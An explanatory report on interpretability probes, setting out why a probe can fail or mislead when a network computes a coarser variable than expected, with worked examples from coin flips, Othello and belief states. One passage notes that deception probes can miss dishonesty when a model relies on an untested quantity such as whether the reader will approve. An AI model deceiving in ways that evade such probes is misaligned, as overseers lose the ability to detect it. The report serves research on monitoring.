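# When neural networks compute coarser quantities than the intermediate variables humans expect

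## What a probe tests, and what its failure can mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, producing thousands of unlabeled numbers along the way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their most common tools is the probe, a classifier or regression trained to predict a named quantity from the network's internal numbers. If a probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the quantity. Poor predictions have several possible explanations. One that gets little attention is that the network may do its task with a coarser quantity than the one a person would work out to reach the answer.

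### From activations to a score

The numbers that a network computes for a particular input are its activations. They differ from its weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The computation runs in stages called layers, each working on the activations of the layer before. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the text first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own list of numbers. Each layer adds something to that list and leaves the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a step that amounts to

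$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small sub-network that works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, so it is a convenient place to attach a probe.

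*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe. It takes an activation $h$ and computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ turns a weighted sum plus an offset into a prediction. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, while the network stays frozen. The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful probe might work out the predicted quantity by itself from traces of the input in $h$, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

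To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and label each recording with the true value of the quantity. They fit the probe on some of the recordings and score it on the rest, the held-out data, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) describes a typical set-up for multi-step arithmetic, with a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, 10,000 activations for training and 2,000 for testing. For categories, the score is accuracy, which should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. For numbers, it is usually $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

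People often probe for intermediate variables, the quantities a person would compute between the question and the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written text. In a two-step problem with arithmetic modulo 50, the intermediate result has 50 possible values, so a random guess is right 2% of the time. A linear probe could easily read that result from the vectors, which the paper presents as evidence that the model works through the problem in sequence. A failed probe would be much weaker evidence that the model skips the step.

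### Fine and coarse variables

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip closes a contact when the room is below the set point, which turns the heating on, and opens it when the room is above. A person would probably say that the device measures the temperature and compares it with the target. But the wire to the boiler only carries current or doesn't, so a meter attached to it would read the same at 12 degrees as at 17 if both are below the set point.

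Temperature is the fine variable here. "Above or below the set point" is a coarse variable, because it merges many temperatures into one value. A cell is a set of fine values that share one coarse value, and the thermostat's wire has two cells. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that, for any system that groups its inputs this way, anything computed from an input's cell is the same for every input in that cell. So no probe on the wire can recover the temperature in degrees.

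A variable is sufficient for a task if it holds all the information about the input that the task needs, and minimal if it also holds no more than that. For a thermostat that only switches the heating, a variable with two values, "above" and "below" the set temperature, is sufficient. It is also minimal, because merging the two values would remove the information needed for switching. The temperature to a tenth of a degree is sufficient too, but not minimal. If the thermostat also displays the temperature, the two-valued variable is no longer sufficient and the finer one is needed.

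Statistics has many quantities of this kind. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies of it. If we knew how much the true effect varies from study to study, the estimate would depend on only two sums: the total weight of the studies and the weighted total of their results. A network that kept those two sums could discard the individual results without losing accuracy, so a probe for the third study's result might fail even on a network that does the task perfectly.

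Unlike the two sums, a minimal variable may not have a name. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) uses the next-step behavior of a small simulated system of five agents to derive which of its states a predictor must distinguish. The resulting partition has 692 classes, none of which is guaranteed to correspond to a simple statistic that a person would have thought to measure. Someone who probes only for familiar quantities could miss such a variable entirely.

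### What a failed probe can mean

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the two usual explanations for low probe accuracy, that the activations do not capture the information or that a linear probe cannot extract it. Barez and colleagues give nearly the same pair, although they also warn against concluding from a low score that the information is "not encoded". Neither pair includes the possibility that the network encodes a coarser variable, or one that groups the inputs differently.

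If the variable is absent, no kind of probe at any layer should beat a guess made without the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) records a possible case. Researchers found a linear representation of relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. The survey labels this "representation not found", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. A probe can also score poorly because the input does not fully determine the quantity, so this is worth checking too. When Garg moved his transformers to a different kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ for the logarithm of the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to that limit, the probe did about as well as before,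 so its lower score does not by itself show that the representation had decayed.

When a network computes a coarser variable than the one a probe looks for, the probe can partly succeed. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. One of its tasks amounts to tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, with 60 possible arrangements. At one stage, a network carried only 20 distinguishable states, each covering three arrangements that put two particular objects in the same two places. The paper checked this by swapping activations between sequences. A probe for the full arrangement would do far better than the 1 in 60 expected by guessing, but it could not distinguish the three arrangements that share a state. If all arrangements were equally common, its accuracy would level off at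 one in three.

Sometimes a probe fails because the network stores the information in a different form from the one the probe tests for. The best-known example is a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. Linear probes for whether a disc is black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, as Lee and colleagues recount, while probes for whether it belongs to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. Linear probes compute a weighted sum, so they can also miss information arranged in other shapes. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers. A probe can also fail because it is in the wrong place. The thermostat's wire doesn't carry the temperature, but measuring the bend of the metal strip with a ruler would give a fair reading of it.

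The last possibility is that the network's variable and the expected one each separate inputs that the other merges. Mahran points out that two ways of grouping the same inputs can differ in this way, and he expects this to be the usual case. Othello is partly an example. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so neither description is a coarser version of the other. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so it makes sense to say that the colour is present in a different form, but it could not be recovered without the turn.

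We cannot distinguish these cases by accuracy alone. Suppose that a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees from 11 to 30, with each value equally common, and that the set point is between 20 and 21. A blind guess is right 5% of the time. If a network represents only whether the temperature is above or below the set point, a probe for the temperature can reach at most 10%. This is its coarse ceiling, the best accuracy possible from the coarse variable alone. If the network represents only whether the number of degrees is even or odd, the best probe also reaches 10%. A badly matched probe that reads one case in nineteen correctly and guesses the rest gets 10% too. And if the room were at one temperature a tenth of the time, a probe could score 10% by always naming that temperature, without using any information from the network.

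What separates the explanations is the pattern of mistakes, together with the results of other probes.

| What the failure means | Mistakes to expect | What should work instead |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is absent | Guesses that follow whatever is common in the training data | Nothing, at any layer |
| A coarser version is present | Confusion inside cells, little between them | A probe for the coarse variable |
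| It is present in another form or place | No fixed pattern | Another kind of probe, layer or token position |
| The network uses a variable that cuts across it | Confusion between values that the expected grouping keeps apart | A probe for the other variable, if someone thinks of it |

### A good score from a coarse variable

It is just as easy to read too much into a probe's success. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2 as it read the places' names. The probes did very well. But Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this could happen even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because a probe could learn each country's location from its training labels and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they held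 out whole countries from the training data. The probes did worse but still clearly better than random, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a place's coordinates can be predicted from its country alone. A predictor that receives only the true country of each place, and answers with that country's average coordinates, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. His probe on Llama-2 scored lower, at 0.88 for both. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true coordinates, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

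The activations do hold some geography finer than the country, though the first probe's score came mostly from other information. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that country membership predicts and trained new probes on the remainder. Their overall $R^2$ was close to zero, as expected, but within countries their predictions correlated with the true coordinates at 0.55 and 0.53.

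### Present, readable and used

So far, this report has used "the network holds a variable" for three separate claims. A variable is present if the activations determine its value, even if recovering it takes a complicated procedure. It is readable if a simple probe can learn to recover it from a reasonable number of examples. It is used if the network's output depends on it.

Transformers satisfy the first claim almost trivially. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, both before and after training. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no pair with identical activations. Any quantity that the prompt determines is therefore present, in the strict sense, at the last token.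 Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails.

The fine variable is still present, but the differences that encode it may be too small for a probe or the rest of the network to use. In an early layer of one Llama model, the closest pair of activations lay only about 0.001 apart. So the claim that a transformer "holds only the coarse variable" can only sensibly mean that the fine variable is not readable, or that the later layers do not use it. How the recoverable information relates to the directions a model uses for prediction is still an open question, according to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026).

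A linear probe can recover a variable from a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled two coordinates with a random function and fed the result to an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, because the network produced enough different mixtures of its input for some weighted sum of them to approximate each coordinate.

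A probe can decode a variable that the network doesn't use, because activations can contain information left over from earlier steps. Testing whether the network uses a variable requires changing the activations and observing the output. An interchange intervention, for example, replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity on another.

A probe's failure may reveal little about any of the three, as a preregistered experiment shows. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a language model, just before choosing a path in a symbolic environment, represents where the unchosen path would have led. The probe got 2% of paired cases right, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Because the activations come from the same text, the low score was at least partly due to the probe itself. A second design that removed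 some shortcuts scored 52.1%, against 50% for guessing, a difference well within chance. Sion concludes only that these instruments did not detect such representations, not that the model lacks them.

The same limits apply to probes for deception, which researchers train to flag dishonest answers. Researchers can truthfully report that "no deceptive intent was found" both when there is none and when the model relies on a coarser quantity that nobody trained a probe for, such as whether the reader will approve of the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) allows researchers to report a negative result only as "not established", which is usually not enough to support a decision to release a model.

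## Working out which quantity the task requires

Before training a probe, we can work out on paper which distinctions a network needs to do its task. We write down the output the task requires and list the situations the network could be in at the point we will probe. Then we merge any situations that never require different outputs later on, and calculate how well a probe could do with the merged variable alone. This gives us a coarse variable to test for and a score to compare with the probe's result.

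### When two inputs can share a state

Take a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Let $x$ be what it has read so far, $z$ a possible continuation, and $f(xz)$ the output that the task calls for after both. Two beginnings are equivalent if no continuation separates them:

$$x \sim x' \iff f(xz) = f(x'z) \ \text{ for every continuation } z$$

The continuation may be empty, which covers any output due immediately.

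This relation sorts all beginnings into classes. The class is a sufficient variable because, together with the rest of the input, it determines every output still to come. It is also minimal. If a network merged two beginnings from different classes into one internal state, it would give the same output after both, even for a continuation that requires different outputs, so it would get at least one of them wrong. The network can also update the class as it reads, without going back to earlier symbols, because equivalent beginnings $x$ and $x'$ remain equivalent after the same next symbol. If some continuation separated them after that symbol, the symbol followed by that continuation would already have separated $x$ and $x'$.

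These classes come from the theory of finite automata, machines that move among a finite set of states as they read symbols. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton can perform a yes-or-no task on strings exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest automaton that does the task has one state for each class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. For example, an automaton that reports whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones (the parity task) needs only two states, even though there are infinitely many possible strings.

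When the future is random, probabilities replace fixed outputs. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same "causal state" if every possible future has the same probability after both. They proved that causal states predict as well as the complete history, and that any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides them. Causal states need the least memory of any grouping that predicts this well, and they are the only one that needs so little, apart from differences in how histories with probability zero are grouped.

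*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the definition of causal states to systems that receive inputs and return outputs. Two pasts are then equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever the future inputs are. Past coin flips carry no information about future ones, so a network that only predicts the next flip has a single causal state and needs no memory. The extension matters when the network has to answer a question about the flips, because that does require memory.

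A coarse variable with a familiar name may still be insufficient for the task. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the condition that a coarse variable may merge two values only if they have the same downstream effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition when the outcome is heart disease, because one kind of cholesterol lowers the risk and another raises it. In their insurance example, an expensive plan and a cheap plan each have a 90% chance of paying a claim, while a second cheap plan has a 10% chance. Someone predicting payment could merge the first two plans, but not the two cheap ones.

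If even one continuation calls for different outputs on two inputs, the inputs need separate cells. For most language tasks nobody can list every continuation, so searching for one and not finding it is only weak evidence that the inputs can share a cell.

### Ten coin flips

Suppose a recurrent network reads ten fair coin flips, one at a time, and outputs at the end whether at least five were heads. A person would probably count the heads. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the count is sufficient, and we only need to find out which counts the network can treat as the same.

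Working backwards is easiest. After the tenth flip only the answer matters, so there are two cells, 0–4 and 5–10 heads. After nine flips there are three cells, because the answer is already "no" with 0–3 heads, already "yes" with 5–9, and depends on the last flip with exactly 4. The same reasoning gives four cells after eight flips, because a count of 3 can still become 3 or 4, and a count of 4 can become 4 or 5.

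After five flips, the network can't merge any two head counts. If $k$ heads have come up, reaching five takes $5-k$ more from the remaining five flips, and this number is different for each of the six possible counts. For instance, the network must distinguish a count of 2 from a count of 3 because exactly two more heads would bring the first to 4 and the second to 5.

Now suppose that a researcher trains a probe for the exact number of heads, and that the network holds only the required cell. The probe has to give every count in a cell the same answer. Its best choice is the likeliest count in that cell, and it is right whenever that count occurs. Adding this up over the cells gives the coarse ceiling:

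$$\text{coarse ceiling} = \sum_{\text{cells } c} \ \max_{v \in c} P(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the fine values in cell $c$. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten flips, 210 contain four heads and 252 contain five. These are the likeliest counts in the two final cells, so the ceiling is $462/1024$, or 45.1%. After nine flips, 84 of the 512 sequences contain three heads, 126 contain four and 126 contain five, so the ceiling is $336/512$, or 65.6%.

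| Flips read | Cells that the answer requires | Coarse ceiling for the exact count | Always guessing the commonest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5–6 | 98.4% | 31.3% |
| 7 | 0–1, 2, 3, 4, 5–7 | 93.0% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 0–2, 3, 4, 5–8 | 82.0% | 27.3% |
| 9 | 0–3, 4, 5–9 | 65.6% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 0–4, 5–10 | 45.1% | 24.6% |

At the end, the network holds only the answer to a yes-or-no question, but a reader could easily mistake either of the last two ceilings for evidence of counting. A probe that picks the right count out of eleven 45.1% of the time does nearly twice as well as always guessing five, and about five times as well as guessing at random. It would only ever answer "four" or "five", but its answer would be within one of the true count in 77% of sequences, so its errors would look like those of a slightly noisy counter. A regression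 probe would reach an $R^2$ of 0.64 at the end and 0.79 after nine flips.

The ceilings on probe accuracy fall from 100% to 45.1% over the second half of the sequence because the network would be discarding only information that can no longer affect its answer. A researcher who probed after every flip might also misread this fall as the network losing count.

The ceiling depends on how common each value is in the data used to score the probe. If all eleven final counts were equally common in the test sequences, the ceiling would be the number of cells divided by the number of counts, $2/11$ or 18.2%. A score clearly above the ceiling would show that the activations hold more than the coarse variable, but a lower score would not determine what the network holds.

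### Next output, later outputs and best action

The cells depend on which outputs the network has to get right. Suppose it must output, after every flip, whether there have been five heads yet. After five flips, getting only the next output right requires three cells. The output will be "no" if there have been 0 to 3 heads, will depend on the next flip if there have been 4, and will be "yes" if there have been 5. Getting all the later outputs right requires six cells, the same as before. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as the limit of this kind of refinement, in which we group histories by their probabilities for the next symbol, then split the groups using the next two symbols, then three, and so on.

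Both targets can apply within one transformer. The last layer's activations at a token are used only to predict the next token, while later tokens can draw on activations from earlier layers. So a distinction that matters only for predicting later tokens may be present in the middle layers and absent from the last. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for some belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of the world.

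If the network only has to choose an action, it may need even fewer cells. For example, it might have to bet, after five of ten flips, on whether the final count of heads will reach five. The chances of this are 1, 6, 16, 26, 31 and 32 in 32 for current counts from 0 to 5. Reporting the probability would require all six cells, but betting requires only two, since the best bet is "no" up to one head and "yes" from three heads on. At two heads the odds are even, so that count can go in either cell. The minimal grouping is therefore not unique, and the maximum accuracy of a probe for the exact count depends on which grouping the network uses. It is 62.5% if the network groups two heads with the lower counts, and 46.9% if it groups them with the higher ones.

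The required quantity also depends on how errors are penalized. If a wrong "yes" were penalized five times as heavily as a wrong "no", the best bet would be "yes" only with four or more heads. A network trained under one set of penalties may therefore lack a distinction that another set requires. The variable that is sufficient for the whole future avoids this problem because, as *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes, it supports the optimal prediction strategy under any reasonable measure of loss.

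For a real network, we should derive the cells from the training objective as the developers implemented it, which may be easier to satisfy than the task's name suggests. Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, trained small transformers to predict an internal code for the next patch of an image. The network also learned the code, so it could get a perfect score by giving every patch the same one. On images of handwritten digits, two altered versions of the training reached a perfect score, but the best linear probes identified the digit only 50% and 60% of the time. The unaltered version scored slightly worse on its own objective, but its best probe reached 87%. Hong ran each version only once, with a short training budget, but proved that identical codes give a perfect score.

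### Why a trained network may hold something else

The minimal variable is what a network needs at a given moment, but a trained network may do its task in another way. After nine flips, a network can merge the counts from 0 to 3 only if it tracks how many flips remain. A simpler recurrent network could count heads and stop counting at five, using six states throughout. It would answer every sequence correctly but never merge the low counts. The ceiling for the exact count would then be 74.6% after nine flips and 62.3% at the end. It therefore makes sense to calculate a ceiling for each plausible mechanism, as well as for the minimal one.

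A transformer need not keep a running state, because it can look back at every flip. For our task, one attention step at the last position could add up all ten flips, and a probe at the fifth position might find no count even though every answer is right. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can reproduce any finite automaton's states on a sequence of length $T$ with a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. They call these solutions shortcuts because they replace the automaton's $T$ steps with a few parallel layers. They also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best run (usually out of 20) got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind.

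A shortcut can use a finer variable than the task requires. Parity has only two values, but a transformer can compute it by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which half the symbols were ones on average. Accuracy fell when they changed that proportion, and it was poor on sequences with unusual numbers of ones. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy. We would expect the transformer's errors if it had learned which counts are odd only for counts common in training. If the transformer stores the count along a line, a linear probe for parity would fail at that stage, because no single threshold separates odd counts from even ones.

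In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), transformers tracked a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then fours, then eights, so a middle layer held the combined effect of a recent stretch of moves rather than the current arrangement. The experiments found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. Some models first computed whether the arrangement was an even or odd number of swaps from the start. With five objects, this narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60. If a layer held only that, a probe for the full arrangement could be right just 1 time in 60, which is easy to mistake for guessing.

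Training may also leave distinctions that the task does not need. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on parity and extracted an automaton from the activations throughout training. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence. Then states began to merge, and the network became accurate on sequences far longer than any in training. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output, as the equivalence rule requires. But many pairs that could have merged did not, and the final automaton had far more than the two states needed for parity.

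Van Rossem and Saxe attribute merging to the fact that similar activations produce similar outputs. When two sequences call for the same outputs and the network already handles one correctly, moving the other's activation towards that of the first reduces the error. In their model, this leads to merging only when there is enough training data and the initial weights are small, and states for short sequences may never merge. Earlier experiments in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) are consistent with this, since the automata extracted from recurrent networks tended to shrink as training continued after the networks had learned the task. The evidence from transformers is less clear. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention pattern but not in the hidden layer.

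Training can also produce a variable that is too coarse. If the training coins landed heads 90% of the time, a network that always answered "yes" would be right on more than 99.9% of sequences, and learning to count would barely improve its accuracy. Even with fair coins, a network that ignored the last flip could be right 87.7% of the time. So we should work out the cells for the data the network trained on, and check the network's accuracy on rare cases before assuming it represents everything the task requires.

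### Does training discard what the task does not need?

The best-known theory on this question is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000 and later applied to neural networks. It measures information in bits. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is how much an internal representation $Z$ reveals about the input $X$, and $I(Z;Y)$ is how much it reveals about the correct output $Y$. An ideal representation minimises

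$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much each bit about the output is worth. If the representation must keep everything about the output, the optimum is the minimal sufficient variable. In the coin example, the full sequence contains 10 bits, the number of heads 2.71 bits, and the final answer 0.96 bits. With a small $\beta$, the optimum also gives up some information that the task needs.

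In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training moves networks towards this optimum in two phases. Networks first gain information about the output, and then, in a longer compression phase, lose irrelevant information about the input. They argued that this compression helps networks generalise to new inputs. If compression were universal, probes for quantities the task doesn't require would normally fail after successful training.

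Later experiments did not support such a general claim. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, while Gabrié and colleagues did find compression with ReLU when the input contained information irrelevant to the task. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the ReLU networks without compression still generalised well. It proposes a different measure, based on what inputs reveal jointly but not separately, and finds compression phases with that measure where the standard one shows none. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) argues that compression usually comes from layers that get narrower through the network, rather than from training itself.

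Part of the disagreement is about measurement. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the true mutual information between input and activations is usually infinite, so published figures depend heavily on how researchers rounded or grouped the activations. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided this in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* by training 375 networks whose measured units output only 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite. They also measured only layers small enough for reliable estimates, which means about ten units with 10,000 test images.

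In most of Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments, the measured layer's information about the input ended training at least a quarter below its peak. One network trained on handwritten digits ended with little more than ten activation patterns in that layer, about one for each digit. That is close to the minimal variable for the task, and a probe for the slant of the handwriting would find almost nothing. However, more compressed networks were not consistently more accurate on new data. In the runs they plot, the information also peaked in the first round of training, so much of what the networks lost was distinctions produced by their random initial weights.

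The evidence for language models is newer. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters and found both phases. The representations expanded, then slowly approached the theoretical limit on compression. Smaller models struggled to compress late in training. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers grouped activations by direction and mostly described the input and output by single tokens. Their result therefore describes average compression and does not show whether a model has lost a particular distinction, such as four heads versus three.

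In a transformer, "discarding" a distinction can only mean making it hard to read or leaving it unused, and the theory does not guarantee that a model will do either. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a model can depart from the ideal by losing information its predictions need or by keeping information they don't need.

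## Ruling out a fault in the probe

A probe can miss the variable we're looking for even if the network holds exactly that variable. We may have labeled the variable in a way that doesn't match the network's version of it, looked in the wrong layer, used too simple a probe, or collected too little data. We need to rule out these faults before drawing any conclusion about the network.

### Labels that match the network's variable

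The Othello network from the first section is the best-studied example. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict a legal next move, using 20 million lists of random legal moves but without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, so it seemed likely to be tracking the board somehow.

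Li and colleagues then trained linear probes to label each square black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, the probes got 20.4% of squares wrong. On an untrained network they got 26.7% wrong, so training the network seemed to have added little. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%.

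An accuracy of about 80% requires very little information about colour. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76% of the time.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares probing the same network with discs labeled black or white and with discs labeled "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is.

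| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |
| None (always the commonest state for that square and move) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |

The nonlinear probe could recover a disc's colour because it can learn to multiply, whereas a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of the current player and $-1$ for one of the opponent's, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The disc's colour is then the product $m \times t$, with $+1$ for black. If all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with both, so the best-fitting weighted sum gives each a weight of zero.

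We could have predicted the better labels from the task. Swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so the network only needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move, not which are black.

Other researchers have since confirmed the result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks and found that the "mine" and "yours" probes worked even with a single layer. Such probes reached 99.4% on 10,000 new games in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the finding to several variants of the rules, although the probes performed worse in early layers and in networks trained on a mixture of games.

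*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) covered seven kinds of language model but did not repeat the comparison between the two sets of labels. After linearly mapping one model's activations to another's, Yuan and Søgaard found cosine similarities of 69% to 97%, which suggests that different models learn similar representations of the game. However, the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24–38% of the time. The study therefore can't show whether a model that reliably chooses legal moves represents colour or ownership.

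The scale of the labels can also affect a probe for a numerical variable. If the labels are skewed, a few very large values can dominate a least-squares fit. Garg probed for the logarithm of the studies' total weight because the raw totals were heavily skewed.

### Layers and positions

Shai and colleagues describe a case in which no single layer was the right one to probe. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from the Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process, which produces zeros and ones in groups of three. The first two digits of each group are random. The third is their "exclusive or", which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a sequence might begin 011, 110, 000.

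The process has five hidden states. It can be at the start of a group, past a first digit of 0 or of 1, or about to produce a forced 0 or a forced 1. Someone who joins partway through a sequence doesn't know where the groups begin and can only assign a probability to each state. These five probabilities form the belief state $\eta$. After each new digit $x$, an ideal observer updates it:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

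The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of producing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Only 36 different belief states can occur.

For every input, the researchers computed the correct belief state $b$ and recorded the activations $a$. They then used least squares to find the $W$ and $c$ that made $Wa + c$ as close as possible to $b$. The fit was poor at every individual layer, including the final one, but good when they joined the activations from all the layers into one long list.

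The failure at the final layer fits the earlier point that this layer only has to predict the next token. An observer who knows that a group is about to start and one who knows that the group's first digit was 0 should both expect 0 and 1 with equal probability, so the final layer can merge their belief states.

Shai and colleagues also checked whether next-digit predictions alone could explain the result. For each pair of belief states, they measured the distance between the two points that the regression recovered. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95), but matched those between the next-digit probabilities much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). Both values measure how well the distances agree, not how accurate the probe is. Joining layers weakens this evidence because it gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a chance fit more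 likely. The paper shows checks with shuffled labels and held-out data only for Mess3, a simpler process.

Later work suggests that the best place to probe varies a good deal. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that the first attention layer does only part of the belief update and that later layers refine it. A probe for the exact belief state might therefore do poorly at the first layer even if the network ends up with the right answer.

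Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden processes. In these models, probing a single layer was enough to recover the belief states. The best $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, and the best layer could be early or late. Near the start of a sequence, when the models were still inferring what kind of process had generated it, probes recovered only a blurred version of the belief states. Someone who probed only those positions could have mistaken an early stage of learning for a coarse variable.

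### Information that a weighted sum cannot read

A puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, contains a small network that detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a person or a country. The network gets each feature right more than 95% of the time. The goal is to identify the feature that a linear probe can't find in one of the hidden layers.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Linear probes scored at least 0.995 on seven of the features but only 0.487 on "country", while a small nonlinear probe scored 0.987 on "country".

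The network represented "country" on the same line as "food". Texts that mention food lie towards one end of the line and texts that don't lie towards the other, but mentioning a country moves a text towards the middle. No single threshold separates the middle from both ends, but distance from the middle works much better. The squared position along the food line alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

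A network can also be deliberately trained to represent a feature in a form that a nonlinear probe can read but a linear probe can't. A second network learned the same eight features with a penalty for letting a linear classifier find the country. It still detected countries accurately, but the linear probe's AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.97 for the nonlinear probe.

Optimal prediction doesn't require a linear representation either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief state linearly. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a linear probe can fail even on linear features under superposition, where a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

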